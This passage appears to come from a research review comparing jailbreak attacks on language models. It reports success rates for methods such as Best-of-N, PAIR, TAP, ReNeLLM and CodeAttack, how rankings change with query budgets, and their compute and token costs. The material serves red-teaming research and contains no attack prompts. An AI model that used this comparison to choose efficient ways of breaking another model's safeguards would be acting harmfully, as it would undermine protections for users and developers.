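He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 queries to the target for each request. The table shows the success rates of five of them:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, random changes | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| PAIR, guided refinement | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
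| TAP, guided search with branches | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| ReNeLLM, rewriting inside a scenario | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack, eight fixed templates | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

Best-of-N had a higher average than six of the seven attacks that use a second language model. But the result depends heavily on the target, since PAIR and TAP were much stronger on GPT-4o. Those guided attacks also used models with only seven billion parameters to write their prompts, and a more capable model might do better.

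The ranking can also change with the number of queries allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but Best-of-N was ahead after 100. Guided refinement helps most when queries are scarce. With more queries, independent random tries may find answers that a search building on its earlier prompts misses.

Counting queries to the target leaves out the attacker's own computation. ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.9 target queries per request, but it may call its rewriting model many times before each one. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the computation for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Generating a 256-token answer takes 3.8 trillion arithmetic operations, and reading a new prompt adds about two to three trillion. One PAIR refinement takes 97 trillion, and one GCG step takes 330 trillion. An attacker could therefore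 try nearly 50 random versions of a request with the computation needed for one GCG step.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation GCG, PAIR and a random method need to succeed on half the requests. The random method picks one of eight known templates at random for each try. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed 400 trillion operations, PAIR 39 trillion and the random method 23 trillion. The random method needed the least on all nine models attacked directly, though the calculation leaves out the human expertise in its templates.

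The paper's absolute operation counts are doubtful because, by its own formula, one call to its eight-billion-parameter judge takes about 32 trillion operations, more than the total given for the random method on Qwen2.5 7B. Counting a judge call in every try would narrow the gap between PAIR and random templates, but GCG would still need far more operations.

Attacks that make the same number of queries can still use very different numbers of tokens. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a prefix of 100 example exchanges and needed 218 tries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match 6,000 ordinary ones. That is 28 times fewer tries, but the saving in tokens is smaller because each prompt is much longer. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) compares attacks by the number of tokens the target processes, and finds that adding harmless context beat plain Best-of-N at every budget tested. Fang and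 colleagues likewise plot success against tokens per query for the attacks in Jailbreak Foundry. PAIR has a high success rate but uses many more tokens than ReNeLLM, which has competitive results.
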